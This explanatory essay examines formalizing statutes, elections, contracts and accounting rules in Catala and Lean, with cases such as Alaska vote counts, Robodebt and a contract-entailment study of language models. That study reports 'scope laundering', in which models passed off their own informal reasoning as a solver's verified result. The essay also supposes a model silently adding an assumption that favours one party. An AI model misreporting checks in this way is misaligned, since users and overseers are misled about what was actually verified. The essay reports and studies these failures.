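Catala is a programming language for statutes, developed at the French research institute Inria with the help of lawyers, including Lawsky. It builds default logic into the language, and programmers write each piece of code directly below the provision it translates. Its designers tested it on French family benefits, which go to households with dependent children. Since a 2015 reform, high-income households receive less, but under article L755-12 of the Social Security Code, the income cap does not apply to families with a single child in France's overseas territories.

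That makes a rule, an exception, and an exception to the exception. With invented amounts, and in slightly simplified notation, a Catala version could look like this:

```
label full definition amount equals €100

label capped exception full definition amount
  under condition income > €80,000
  consequence equals €50

exception capped definition amount
  under condition overseas and children = 1
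  consequence equals €100
```

The words `full` and `capped` are labels, and `exception capped` means that this definition overrides the one labeled `capped`. To find the amount for a family, the program checks a definition's exceptions before using the definition itself, and does the same for exceptions to exceptions.

| Family | Provision that decides | Monthly amount |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland, two children, income €50,000 | General rule | €100 |
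| Mainland, two children, income €120,000 | Income cap | €50 |
| Overseas, two children, income €120,000 | Income cap | €50 |
| Overseas, one child, income €120,000 | Exception to the cap | €100 |

If two definitions apply and neither overrides the other, Catala stops with an error. This would happen for the second family if the programmer left out `exception full`, because the program would have two amounts and no rule for choosing between them. Merigoux and colleagues regard such a conflict as a sign of either a programming mistake or "a fatal flaw in the law". Stopping is much safer than picking an amount, and far better than following ordinary logic, in which a contradiction implies every statement.

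The real rules take up 27 articles of the Social Security Code and several executive orders. The Catala version, including the legal text, is about 1,500 lines long. When Merigoux and colleagues compared its results with those of the French government's online benefits simulator, they found no discrepancy. They then read the simulator's published source code and found that it left out the exception for single-child families overseas. In the example, this is like deleting the last three lines, so that the fourth family gets €50 instead of €100. The simulator's developers fixed the mistake after the researchers reported it.

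People found this error because they had just worked through every article of the law and knew what to look for. Neither a theorem nor the test cases revealed it. The error was in a simulator, which gives estimates, so it does not show that the benefits office paid anyone the wrong amount.

The same kind of close work reveals choices that readers of a statute may not notice. Section 121 of the US tax code exempts part of the profit from selling a home if the seller has owned it and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. To write this in Catala, the team had to decide how many days make up two years (730, because a regulation fixes each year at 365) and whether the years of ownership and residence have to overlap (they don't). The team also wrote a machine-checked proof that the most delicate step in translating Catala into an ordinary programming language preserves what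 the program computes. The proof covers only that step, so it would still hold if the Catala code gave the wrong number of days.

Lawyers are supposed to catch mistakes of that kind by reading the code next to the law. Merigoux and colleagues tested this with 18 French law students who had never programmed. The students got a short introduction and the code for the start of Section 121, with a comparison reversed so that it said "at least" instead of "at most" or the other way around. After a question-and-answer session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required, but five of them had missed the error, which could reverse the outcome of a case. The researchers still found the result encouraging for such a short course, and the students didn't know American tax law.

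Catala has not replaced the software that pays French benefits. By March 2026 its team had completed two proofs of concept, one with the national family benefits fund and one with the tax authority (Université Paris-Saclay, *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award*, 2026). Researchers have also used it to study housing benefits, which cost about 18 billion euros a year and go to more than 5.5 million recipients (Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani, *Règles, calcul et politique*, 2022). They could not get access to the official program, Cristal, so they rebuilt the calculation and interviewed the officials who write the rules. *Rules, Computation and Politics* identifies three types of small choices that had gone unnoticed when the rules were turned into a program.

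Formalizing tax software is different from formalizing tax law. In *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*, Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko (2021) reverse-engineered the French tax authority's existing income tax system, built a modern replacement for its compiler, and checked the replacement against the authority's private tests. The authority decided to adopt it. However, the standard of correctness was the old system, so any misreading of the tax code in that system would carry over. American tax software has a similar gap. Lawsky points out in Communications of the ACM that programs such as TurboTax encode government forms, which are not law, and that the government made most of the judgment calls when it designed the forms.

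### Counting votes in Alaska

The most thorough recent attempt to connect a statute, a proof and official results is *Counting by the Book* (Horowitz, 2026), which wrote Alaska's rules for counting ranked-choice votes in Lean and applied them to published ballot records from 115 contests in 2022 and 2024. Under these rules, voters rank the candidates. If nobody has a majority of first choices, the candidate with the fewest votes drops out, and each of that candidate's ballots moves to the voter's next remaining choice. This repeats until two candidates are left.

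The work has three layers. The *vocabulary* defines the things the statute is about, such as ballots, rounds and skipped rankings. The *specification* uses this vocabulary to define which outcomes the statute permits. The *implementation* is a program that counts the votes. Horowitz proved in Lean that the implementation produces exactly the outcomes the specification permits, for every possible election. No such proof can show that the first two layers match the law. That match "can only be judged by a reader", so Horowitz kept the wording of both layers as close to the statute's as possible.

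Even the basic rule took some interpretation, though of a kind nobody would dispute. The statute explains what happens to a ballot *if* the candidate with the fewest votes is defeated, but never states that this candidate is defeated. Horowitz infers it from another provision, under which officials draw lots to decide which candidate is defeated when two tie for the fewest votes.

Lean's kernel then checked the full result of each contest. Horowitz grouped identical ballots to keep this manageable. The 192,289 ballots in the August 2022 special election for the US House contain only 691 different patterns. AI models, mainly Claude Opus 5.5, helped write the proofs, and Horowitz wrote or reviewed every major definition and theorem statement.

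Alaska's counting software is proprietary, so outsiders cannot inspect it. Horowitz therefore built a second program, the reproduction model, by varying the counting rules until the results matched the official reports. Of the 115 contests, 22 went beyond the first round. Only one combination of rules that Horowitz tried matched every number in all 22 reports, and it differed from the one in the statutory model.

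The two models differ on 75 ballot records across 10 contests. The statutory model counts each of these ballots for a candidate in at least one round where the reproduction model counts it for no one. Both models produce the same winner in all 115 contests, and the final margins never differ by more than seven votes.

### One ballot, two readings

Ballot 82311, from the November 2022 election for the US House, shows how most of these differences arise. The voter marked Nick Begich as first, second and third choice, and Sarah Palin as fourth. Two rules bear on it:

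- Under a state regulation on *duplicate rankings*, officials count a candidate marked more than once at the highest of those rankings and "disregard the remaining rankings for that candidate".
- Under the statute, a *skipped ranking* is a blank ranking with another candidate marked further down. Two skipped rankings in a row make a ballot inactive once the count reaches them, and it then counts for nobody.

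For this ballot, the question is whether a mark that officials disregard leaves a blank. Neither the statute nor the regulation defines "blank".

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The voter's marks | Begich | Begich | Begich | Palin | none |
| Repeated marks stay on the ballot | Begich | not blank | not blank | Palin | blank |
| Repeated marks are erased | Begich | blank | blank | Palin | blank |

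Both models count the ballot for Begich in the first round, and Chris Bye's elimination doesn't affect it. When Begich is eliminated, the count moves down the ballot. In Horowitz's statutory model, the repeated marks can't give Begich another vote, but they still fill those rankings, so none has been skipped and the vote goes to Palin. In the reproduction model, the second and third rankings are blank, so the ballot has two skipped rankings in a row and becomes inactive.

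Duplicate rankings account for 72 of the 75 differences. The other three come from *overvotes*, where a voter gives the same ranking to two candidates. On ballot 241786, the voter ranked Begich first, both Bye and a write-in candidate second, and Palin third. Under the statute, an overvote makes a ballot inactive when it occurs "at the highest ranking for a continuing candidate". Bye and the write-in are already out of the race when Begich drops out, so the statutory model skips the second ranking and counts the ballot for Palin. The reproduction model ignores the overvote and everything below it, including the ranking for Palin.

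It is unclear whether Alaska miscounted 75 ballots. On overvotes, Horowitz has a fairly strong textual argument, because the official treatment seems to give the words about a continuing candidate no effect. Alaska's courts also prefer reasonable readings of election law that preserve votes. But the ballot measure that created the counting rules also requires a pamphlet warning voters that their ballot won't count if they give two candidates the same ranking, which is stricter than either model.

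The correct treatment of duplicate rankings is less clear. Horowitz's main objection is that the reproduction model is inconsistent, because it treats a repeated mark as absent when checking for skipped rankings but as present when checking for overvotes. Horowitz could not determine whether Alaska's election officials chose this or whether it is a side effect of the software. The model could consistently keep repeated marks for both checks or erase them for both, and Horowitz does not claim that the law settles which is right. With the official treatment of overvotes unchanged, keeping the marks would let 72 more ballots count for a candidate in at least one round, and erasing them would let 46 more do so. The number of ballots that officials should have treated differently therefore depends on which option is legally correct, and a proof in Lean cannot establish that.

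The comparison also depends on the published ballot records, which Horowitz's theorems assume are correct and which leave out ballots that officials counted only by hand. How the official software treated any individual ballot is inferred from the totals.

These details could decide an election. One contest in the data, for a state House seat in 2022, had a final margin of seven votes, although the two models agree on every ballot in it. In Oakland, California, officials declared Nick Resnick the winner of a 2022 school board election that Mike Hutchinson had won, because they had misconfigured their software for certain mismarked ballots. Horowitz argues that a checked proof of the result would have exposed the error before certification. That seems right if the specification treated those ballots correctly, as it probably would have if someone had been forced to write the rule down.

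### Robodebt: an exact formula that was not the law

The competing rules in Alaska were all plausible readings of the same text, but a formula can also be precise and have no legal basis. From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government ran Robodebt, a program to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It compared the income recipients had reported with the annual income in their tax records. If a recipient did not supply more detailed evidence, the system could divide the annual income by 26 and treat the result as the person's income in every two-week period. But the law based benefits on the income a person actually had in each two-week period.

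In a simplified example, the full benefit is 500 dollars a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for every dollar of income above 100. Someone earns 2,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights and claims nothing, then loses the job and claims the full benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year. Averaging the 26,000 dollars over the whole year gives an income of 1,000 a fortnight, which reduces the benefit to 50. The system would calculate an overpayment of 450 × 13 = 5,850 dollars, although the person was entitled to every payment.

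In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had calculated by averaging was not valid. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy said the government had unlawfully asserted at least 1.76 billion Australian dollars in debts against about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in its July 2023 report.

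If the government had used its own formula as the specification, a programmer could easily have proved that the software was correct. The program did divide by 26. The result would have been different if someone had written down the statutory rule separately and tried to prove that averaging gives the same answer:

```
def benefit (income : Nat) : Nat := 500 - (income - 100) / 2

theorem averaging_ok (annual income : Nat) (steady : annual = 26 * income) :
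    benefit (annual / 26) = benefit income := by
  have h : annual / 26 = income := by omega
  rw [h]
```

Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at 0, as the rule requires. The theorem compares the benefit based on average income with the benefit based on income in a single fortnight. Its proof depends on the assumption `steady`, that annual income is exactly 26 times the income in that fortnight. Without this assumption the theorem is false, and the person who lost a job halfway through the year is a counterexample.

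For statutes that work as calculations, formalization can prove that software follows a particular reading of the law. The attempt also exposes choices and assumptions that would otherwise stay hidden in the code, such as whether a disregarded mark is blank or whether people earn the same amount every fortnight. Somebody with authority still has to act on them. Robodebt relied on the second assumption, even though government lawyers had warned in late 2014, before the program began, that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the legislation.

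## Legal terms that call for judgment

The law behind Robodebt was clear, but the government applied a different formula. In other disputes, everyone uses the right rule, but it doesn't settle the answer. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958) with an imaginary rule against taking a vehicle into the public park. The rule plainly bars cars, but it is unclear whether it also bars bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and airplanes.

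Hart called the clear cases the core of a rule's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. Deduction can't settle the doubtful cases, because it only shows what follows once somebody has decided whether a toy car is a vehicle. "Logic is silent on how to classify particulars", Hart wrote, so somebody has to take responsibility for the classification. In 1931, for example, the US Supreme Court had to decide whether an airplane was a "vehicle" under a law against taking stolen vehicles across state lines, and ruled that it was not.

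### Why a better definition does not close the gap

In the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart wrote that legal rules have an open texture, a term the philosopher Friedrich Waismann had introduced in 1945. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts 2019) explains that a term has open texture if there could be a thing for which neither the way people use the term nor the facts about the thing determine whether the term applies. One of Waismann's examples was gold, which its spectrum seems to define precisely. If chemists found a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but also gave off a new kind of radiation, nothing anyone had said or done before would settle whether to call it gold.

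Legislators also have to deal with ordinary words whose meaning becomes unclear. The meaning of "mother" was rarely in doubt until technology allowed one woman to supply the egg, another to carry the child and a third to raise it. The word appears even in the opening provision of the British Nationality Act.

Hart gives two reasons why more careful drafting can't remove open texture. Legislators don't know every combination of circumstances the future will bring, and their aims are partly unsettled as a result. Whoever banned vehicles from the park preferred quiet to cars, but never considered whether to prefer quiet to children in electric toy cars. Courts have principles of interpretation for such cases, but these principles also use general words that need interpretation.

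A formal definition can still be made to cover every case. Hart imagines a judge who decides that a vehicle is anything that normally travels on land, can carry a person and can propel itself. This definition bans the electric toy car and allows the bicycle, regardless of the effect on the park. It settles such cases "in advance, but also in the dark". This mistake differs from those in CLEVER, where the text usually had a meaning that the formula failed to capture. Hart's rule doesn't decide the case of the toy car, so a formula that decides it can't be faithful to the rule.

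A faithful version has to leave gaps, which Lean allows:

```
inductive Thing where
  | car | bus | motorcycle | poppyBed | toyCar | other

def banned : Thing → Option Bool
  | .car | .bus | .motorcycle => some true
  | .poppyBed => some false
  | _ => none
```

`Option Bool` means that the answer may be true, false or `none`, which stands for "undetermined". The function bans cars, buses and motorcycles, allows a bed of poppies, and returns `none` for the toy car. But Lean needs the full list of things at the start, so anything nobody foresaw has to go in as `other`, and a person or an AI system has to notice that it belongs there.

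### Other kinds of doubt

People can be unsure how a rule applies for reasons unrelated to open texture, and a formalizer has to treat each reason differently.

| Source of doubt | Example | What a formalizer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | A sign bans "cars and bicycles without a permit", and a driver has a permit | Write down both readings and prove the result under each |
| Vagueness | A rule bans "heavy" vehicles | Set a threshold, if someone with authority has chosen one |
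| Open texture | A delivery robot arrives at a park whose rule dates from 1958 | List the settled cases and return "undetermined" for the rest |
| Deliberate standard | Drivers must take "reasonable" care | Leave the predicate for a person to fill in |
| Disputed fact | Witnesses disagree about whether the car passed the gate | Take the fact as an input that someone has to establish |

An ambiguous text usually has only a few readings, and if they all give the same result, nobody has to choose between them. For example, the two versions of Alaska's vote-counting rules counted 75 ballots differently but produced the same winner in all 115 contests.

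A vague term such as "heavy" has no sharp boundary, although everyone knows what kind of fact it depends on. For Waismann, the crucial difference between vagueness and open texture is that "vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot." Shapiro and Roberts make "tall" precise by stipulating a height of at least 1.835 meters, and a programmer can do the same for "heavy" in one line of Lean. But if the legislature wrote "heavy" and the programmer writes "over 3.5 tons", the programmer has made law without authority. Ben-Yami, in the journal *Philosophical Investigations*, criticizes Waismann for seeming to think that only definitions draw boundaries. If practice can draw them too, a list of agreed cases may be more faithful to a term than any formula.

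Lawyers distinguish rules, which specify particular actions in advance, from standards, which leave the judgment to whoever applies them. "Drive no faster than 30 kilometers an hour" is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. Hart explains that legislators choose standards when cases vary too much to sort out beforehand. They may require an industry to charge a "fair rate" and let an agency work out what is fair, or require reasonable care and let courts judge afterward whether someone took it. "Good faith" in contract law is a standard, as is fair presentation in accounting. Replacing "reasonable speed" with 30 kilometers an hour in a formalization changes the law, because a driver who passes a crowd of small children at 29 now complies. It is safer to leave a predicate such as `Reasonable` open and decide only the extreme cases in advance.

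In a dispute over facts, the gap is in the evidence. If people would still disagree about the outcome after agreeing on everything that happened, the dispute is about the law.

### A 1968 definition and a gun kit

Real disputes often combine several of these problems, as in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires firearms dealers to have a license, keep sales records and run background checks. It defines a firearm as a weapon that uses an explosive to fire a projectile, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. In 1968 few people could make a gun at home. Companies now sell kits of parts for making one, and in 2022 the federal firearms agency issued a rule interpreting the definition to cover some of these kits.

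An appeals court held that no gun kit is a weapon, however complete it is. In March 2025 the Supreme Court reversed this by seven votes to two, holding that at least some kits count. Its main example was a kit called "Buy Build Shoot", from which someone who had never seen it before built a pistol in 21 minutes. The Court pointed out that people call a purchase from IKEA a table before they have put it together. It also relied on the Act, which counts a starter gun as a weapon although converting one to fire bullets can take up to an hour. Other kits lack parts or take more skill to assemble. The Court did not decide how complete a kit must be to count, and compared the question to the old puzzle of the heap of sand that loses one grain at a time.

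After this decision, a formalizer could write that a kit is a firearm if it contains every part and takes no more time, skill or equipment to turn into a working gun than a starter gun does. For most other kits, the program would have to return "undetermined". Before the decision, a seller could have obtained a machine-checked proof, based on the appeals court's ruling, that no kit is a firearm, and Lean's kernel would still accept that proof.

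Sellers can avoid the unsettled cases by treating every kit as a firearm. They lose some business but comply with the Act on any reading. A prosecutor deciding whether to charge a seller can't simply treat every kit as a firearm.

### The argument that compliance is not fully formalizable

These difficulties add up to a general argument against proofs of legal compliance:

1. To apply a legal rule, someone has to judge whether its terms cover the case.
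2. A later court can change what the terms cover.
3. The authority to decide whether something is lawful lies with an institution, and a derivation has no such authority.
4. So a proof cannot fully establish that a decision is lawful.

The usual reply to the claim that legal terms call for judgment is that most cases are easy. Schauer (2008) explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Hart devised the example of a rule banning vehicles from a park to answer the American legal realists, some of whom thought rules hardly constrain judges. The realists had been looking at a biased sample, since people seldom go to court over a clear case. Hart himself warned against preoccupation with the penumbra of borderline cases. *Chain of Prompts and Memories for Accessible Symbolic Applications* (Billi, Parenti and colleagues, 2025) reports that rule-based programs already work in credit,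 insurance, welfare and pensions, but handle nuance and exceptions poorly.

But it is not always obvious which cases are easy. Lon Fuller, who replied to Hart in 1958, imagined a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck in perfect working order on a pedestal as a war memorial in the park. The truck is a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule against vehicles should keep it out. Fuller also described a passenger who nods off at night while waiting for a delayed train. The passenger breaks a rule against sleeping in the station, though the rule was aimed at people who would otherwise live there. Fuller concluded that nobody can apply a rule without understanding its purpose.

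Schauer thinks this goes too far. The truck is a puzzle only because the words have a clear meaning that covers it, and nobody would think the rule forbids planting a bed of poppies as a memorial. Legal systems differ in how far they let judges depart from clear words to reach a better result. In *Riggs v. Palmer*, a New York case from 1889, Elmer Palmer had killed his grandfather, whose will left him property. The majority and the dissent agreed that the statute on wills, read literally, gave Palmer the inheritance, but the majority refused it anyway. A program that applied the statute literally would have classified this as an easy case and proved that Palmer should inherit.

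The claim about judgment therefore holds in a weaker form. A proof can handle an easy case, but someone must first judge that nothing about the case is unusual enough to matter.

Textualists, who hold that judges should follow the meaning of the enacted words, reject the claim that courts change what a term covers. The majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (June 2024) wrote that every statute must have "a single, best meaning", fixed when the legislature enacted it. The decision ended the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts accepted a government agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Regulatory Review's *The End of the Chevron Era* (2024) identifies the single best meaning as the most important premise of the Court's reasoning, but the premise is disputed. The legal scholar Gluck (2025) objects that most of the Court's own principles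 of interpretation fail the opinion's test of legitimacy.

Even if the textualists are right, this helps a formalizer little, because a best meaning can exist without anyone knowing what it is. In the gun kit case, the Supreme Court held that "weapon" meant the same in 1968 as it does now, but judges who all professed to follow the text still disagreed about whether the word covers kits. The textualist view does change what went wrong with the seller's proof, since it implies that the premise was false from the start. Otherwise, one could say the premise was true until the Court ruled.

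A court's answer would bind the parties in a way that a formal derivation would not, even if textualists are right that judges only find what is already in the law. *Best Meaning Interpretation* (2025), an article in the Cato Institute's review of the Supreme Court, quotes the old saying that courts are the "mere instruments of the law, and can will nothing". On that view, a correct derivation could find the law's meaning before a judge does. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations*, the Court's opinion recounts that federal courts have always seen themselves as the final arbiters of what statutes mean.

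"Lawful" can mean that the law, correctly read, permits something, or that the courts will uphold it. These can differ because a court's final ruling can be wrong, like an umpire's call in baseball. Because courts have the final say, a proof can't guarantee that they will uphold a decision, even under a statute that consists entirely of arithmetic. A proof may still be evidence of what the law permits, and a legislature could give certain proofs legal force, as it already does with other safe harbors.

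### Proofs that wait for a human finding

A more modest proposal is to prove only that a decision is lawful if a person finds that some condition holds. The reimbursement theorem, which assumed that a dinner was reasonable, and the Prolog program's conclusion that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character both had this form. Suppose a company reimburses an expense if it arose on a business trip, the employee claims it within 30 days, no other budget has already covered it, and it is reasonable. A program can check the trip, the date and the other budgets against the records, so a manager has to judge only whether the dinner was reasonable.

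This answers much of the objection about judgment, because the law or policy was meant to leave that point to a person. A proof's usefulness depends on how much it settles without that person's judgment. "The payment is lawful if a court finds it lawful" is also a valid conditional theorem, but it leaves the whole question to the court. In the expenses example, the manager no longer has to look up dates and budgets, which may be most of the work. In a negligence case, almost everything depends on whether someone took reasonable care, so a proof would add very little.

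The manager also has to know what the question means, for example whether `Reasonable` refers to the price, the company or the number of guests. The list of conditions can also be incomplete. A conditional theorem about wills might require a person to find that the will was genuine and that nobody had forced the grandfather to sign it. Both findings would have been correct in Palmer's case, but they were not enough to decide it. To cover such a case, the theorem would need a further condition that nothing else should change the result, and a person would still have to decide whether that was true, which is the hardest part of the question.

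A conditional proof can establish more when the law assigns the finding to a particular official than when the finding depends on an employee's guess about what a court would think. If a manager finds a dinner reasonable and the tax authority later disagrees, the condition in the theorem was arguably false all along. But according to the excerpt of *Loper Bright* in Tax Notes' *Supreme Court Overrules Chevron*, the best reading of a statute may be that it delegates discretion to an agency. Within the limits of that discretion, which courts still enforce, the official's finding comes close to making the condition true.

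### Contracts under strict logic

All of this assumes that the formalizer knows which points the text leaves open. An experiment with real contracts suggests that people overlook many of them. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, began with ContractNLI, a benchmark based on 607 non-disclosure agreements. Each item pairs a passage from a contract, the premise *P*, with a statement about it, the hypothesis *H*. A label records whether the passage supports the statement ("entailed"), conflicts with it ("contradicted") or does neither ("neutral"). The original labels reflect how people ordinarily interpret contracts. The researchers relabeled a sample by a strict test:

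- *P* entails *H* if *P* ∧ ¬*H* is impossible, so that *P* can't be true while *H* is false.
- *P* contradicts *H* if *P* ∧ *H* is impossible.
- Otherwise the label is "neutral".

| Original label | Strict label | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed | Neutral | 71 |
| Contradicted | Neutral | 18 |
| Neutral | Entailed | 14 |
| Neutral | Contradicted | 4 |
| Entailed | Contradicted | 1 |
| Contradicted | Entailed | 1 |

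The article gives the sample size as 400, but its totals after relabeling (153 entailed, 52 contradicted and 295 neutral) add up to 500, which also fits its other figures better. Working backward from these totals gives 210 items originally labeled as entailed, so about a third of those did not follow from the words alone.

Two annotators agreed on 81.0% of the strict labels, and a logician settled the rest. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.627, implying that chance alone would have produced about 49% agreement. Most disagreements were about whether an item was entailed or neutral. Even annotators trained in formal reasoning had trouble deciding whether a long sentence needed an extra assumption.

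Lawyers read contracts against a background of law and business practice, so they accept inferences that fail the strict test. Wang and colleagues told their annotators not to use such knowledge. For example, if an agreement "may be terminated with 30 days written notice", it does not strictly follow that the company may terminate it, because the clause doesn't specify who may. A lawyer would probably assume that either party may. Similarly, people understand contractual duties to exclude illegal acts, although contracts seldom state this. A court would use this background too, so the strict labels show only what follows from the words, which may differ from what the contract requires.

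Some of the strict labels are debatable. One contract covers all information disclosed, "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". The researchers gave the label "neutral" to the statement that confidential information may include information conveyed verbally, because reaching it requires assuming that speech is a form of disclosure. Most readers would consider that part of knowing what the words mean. A solver does need that fact stated explicitly, but it also needs every other fact about the meaning of words stated explicitly.

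### What the models did

Wang and colleagues then added variants of some items, in which they changed the hypothesis so that it no longer needed the missing assumption. This brought the set to 610 items, on which they tested five language models in several ways. In the direct method, the model read the guidelines and chose a label. In the other two methods shown here, it first translated the premise and the hypothesis into formulas. Then either the model reported what a solver would conclude from them, or the SMT solver Z3 actually ran. The accuracy figures measure agreement with the strict labels:

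| Model | Direct answer | Model simulates the solver | Z3 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Answering "neutral" every time would have scored 48%. Z3's low scores are partly due to broken programs. After three rounds of repair, 28.7% of Llama's code and 23.6% of DeepSeek's was still unusable, but none of Claude's was. The article concludes that formal structure improves accuracy, but simulating the solver beat direct answers for only three of the five models. All five are well behind the best models of late 2026, so newer models would probably write better code.

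Claude's figures also conflict with each other. The article breaks down the errors by type, and for Claude with Z3 they add up to only 12.0% of the items, which would mean an accuracy of 88.0%. For Claude's simulated solver they add up to 19.8%, or an accuracy of 80.2%. If the breakdown is right, the real solver did better than the simulation, and the article's headline comparison is reversed for its best model.

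The worst error for a proof-gated assistant is a false acceptance, in which it labels a neutral item as entailed. Claude did this on 20.3% of the items when it answered directly, 8.9% when it simulated the solver and 3.9% when Z3 ran. Z3 can still produce false acceptances because it reasons correctly from whatever formulas the model provides, even when those formulas misstate the text. For a clause about returning materials on request, the model's translation added permissions and duties that were not in the text.

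Wang and colleagues use the term *scope laundering* for another problem, in which a model asked to run the solver reported that a hypothesis was entailed or contradicted, but the result was neutral when the researchers ran the code. The model had reasoned informally and presented its conclusion as the solver's. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% for Qwen excluding invalid inputs. The opposite case, in which Z3 correctly found an entailment or a contradiction that the model missed, was much rarer, at 0.7% to 4.4%.

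An answer from a simulated solver may well be correct. By the accuracy figures in the table, the simulated solver agreed with the strict labels more often than the real one did for every model. But the user wrongly believes that a solver has checked the answer. This is easy to prevent by having a separate program run the checker and report the result, so that nobody has to rely on the model's account of it.

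### The missing assumption in one clause

One of the contracts lets the recipient use confidential information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". Does it follow that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement? It sounds right, but the strict label is neutral. In Lean, the inference needs two premises:

```
theorem only_stated_purposes (Info Purpose : Type)
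    (MayUse DisclosedFor : Info → Purpose → Prop)
    (Stated : Purpose → Prop)
    (clause : ∀ i p, MayUse i p → DisclosedFor i p)
    (bridge : ∀ i p, DisclosedFor i p → Stated p) :
    ∀ i p, MayUse i p → Stated p :=
  fun i p h => bridge i p (clause i p h)
```

The premise `clause` represents the contract's rule that the recipient may use a piece of information for a purpose only if the other side disclosed it for that purpose. The premise `bridge` is the unstated assumption that every purpose of disclosure appears in the agreement. Without `bridge`, the theorem is false. Suppose the agreement mentions only evaluating a merger, and the other side later sends a design file so that the recipient can repair a machine. The clause allows the recipient to use the file for the repair, even though the agreement does not mention that purpose.

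If another section of the contract provides that all disclosures serve the stated purpose, anyone may add the assumption `bridge` and cite that section. The experiment used passages rather than whole contracts, so the contracts behind some of the 71 items may have had such a section. If a contract has no such section, the two companies can agree on the assumption, or a court can adopt it in a dispute. A lawyer advising a client can rely on it as a prediction of what a court would do. The assumption narrows what the recipient may do with the information, so the recipient's lawyer has good reason to oppose it. A language model that adds `bridge` to complete the proof favors the other company, perhaps without anyone noticing.

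Wang and colleagues propose that the solver find the smallest sets of assumptions that would turn "neutral" into a definite answer, and that a lawyer then decide whether to accept them. This would direct the lawyer to `bridge` without making them review the whole contract. However, the solver can choose only among candidates that a person or a model has supplied, and a small assumption is not necessarily justified. For example, the assumption "If the clause holds, so does the conclusion" is always enough to complete the proof, but it assumes what the lawyer was supposed to decide.

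## Accounting rules and fair presentation

Accounts look easier to verify than contracts because much of accounting is arithmetic. Gould, in *Is AI being asked to solve the wrong problems?*, calls most of it "calculator work" that needs certainty. For example, the opening balances plus the year's movements should equal the closing balances, and totals should equal the sum of their parts. A language model that handles 10,000 records with 99.9% accuracy gets ten wrong, and those ten could be important. A proof-gated assistant would suit this work well, although a spreadsheet formula would usually be enough.

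Mavani's finance assistant is supposed to go further and prove that an answer follows accounting rules. Those rules cover several kinds of property, and a proof can establish much more about some than about others.

| Property | Example | What a proof can establish | What people have to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Debits equal credits | All of it | Only the ledger |
| Bright-line test | A lease runs for at least 75% of the asset's life | The comparison | The asset's expected life |
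| Substance | A "sale" is really a loan | What follows from either answer | The answer |
| Estimate | Losses on loans | The calculation | The forecast |
| Existence | The cash is in the bank | Nothing about the bank | Evidence from outside the company |
| Fair presentation | The accounts as a whole don't mislead | That they meet listed requirements | A judgment about the whole |

### What balanced books leave open

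A company's assets are what it owns, its liabilities are what it owes, and its equity is the difference, which belongs to the owners. So assets always equal liabilities plus equity. Bookkeepers preserve this equation by recording every transaction at least twice, with equal debits and credits. When a company borrows 50, the bookkeeper debits cash by 50, which raises assets, and credits loans by 50, which raises liabilities. Lean can prove that the books still balance:

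```
theorem loan_balances (assets liabilities equity x : Int)
    (h : assets = liabilities + equity) :
    assets + x = (liabilities + x) + equity := by
  omega
```

`Int` is Lean's type for whole numbers, including negative ones, which are needed here because a company can owe more than it owns. The theorem holds for loans of any size and for any company whose books balanced beforehand.

Now suppose the bookkeeper credits the 50 to sales revenue. Revenue raises profit, and profit belongs to the owners, so equity goes up instead of liabilities:

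```
theorem revenue_balances (assets liabilities equity x : Int)
    (h : assets = liabilities + equity) :
    assets + x = liabilities + (equity + x) := by
  omega
```

The same one-word proof works. The company now appears to have earned money that it has to pay back. The books would also balance if the bookkeeper forgot the loan, entered 500 on both sides, or recorded a loan that nobody had made. Gould's list of checks includes that the journals are "complete and balanced", but completeness and balance are different properties. Software can check that a file contains every entry in the accounting system, but not that every transaction led to an entry.

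### Leases that stop at 89%

Some accounting rules contain exact thresholds, and they are almost as easy to formalize as the balance equation. Under SFAS 13, an American standard from 1976, a company that leased a machine had to treat the lease as a purchase with borrowed money if it met any of four tests:

- The company would own the machine by the end of the lease.
- It had the option to buy the machine at a bargain price.
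- The lease ran for at least 75% of the machine's estimated economic life.
- The payments were worth at least 90% of the machine's value, after discounting future payments for interest.

A lease that met one of these tests was a *capital lease*, and both the machine and the debt went on the balance sheet. Any other lease was an *operating lease*, and neither did. In Lean, the two numerical tests look like this:

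```
def MeetsTest (term life payments value : Nat) : Prop :=
  75 * life ≤ 100 * term ∨ 90 * value ≤ 100 * payments

example : ¬ MeetsTest 14 20 8900000 10000000 := by
  unfold MeetsTest
  omega
```

The symbol `∨` means "or" and `¬` means "not". The machine is worth 10 million dollars and should last 20 years. The company leases it for 14 years, and the payments are worth 8.9 million dollars today. The lease runs for 70% of the machine's life and the payments equal 89% of its value, so the lease fails both tests. If the payments were worth 100,000 dollars more, the company would have to report a debt of 9 million dollars instead of none.

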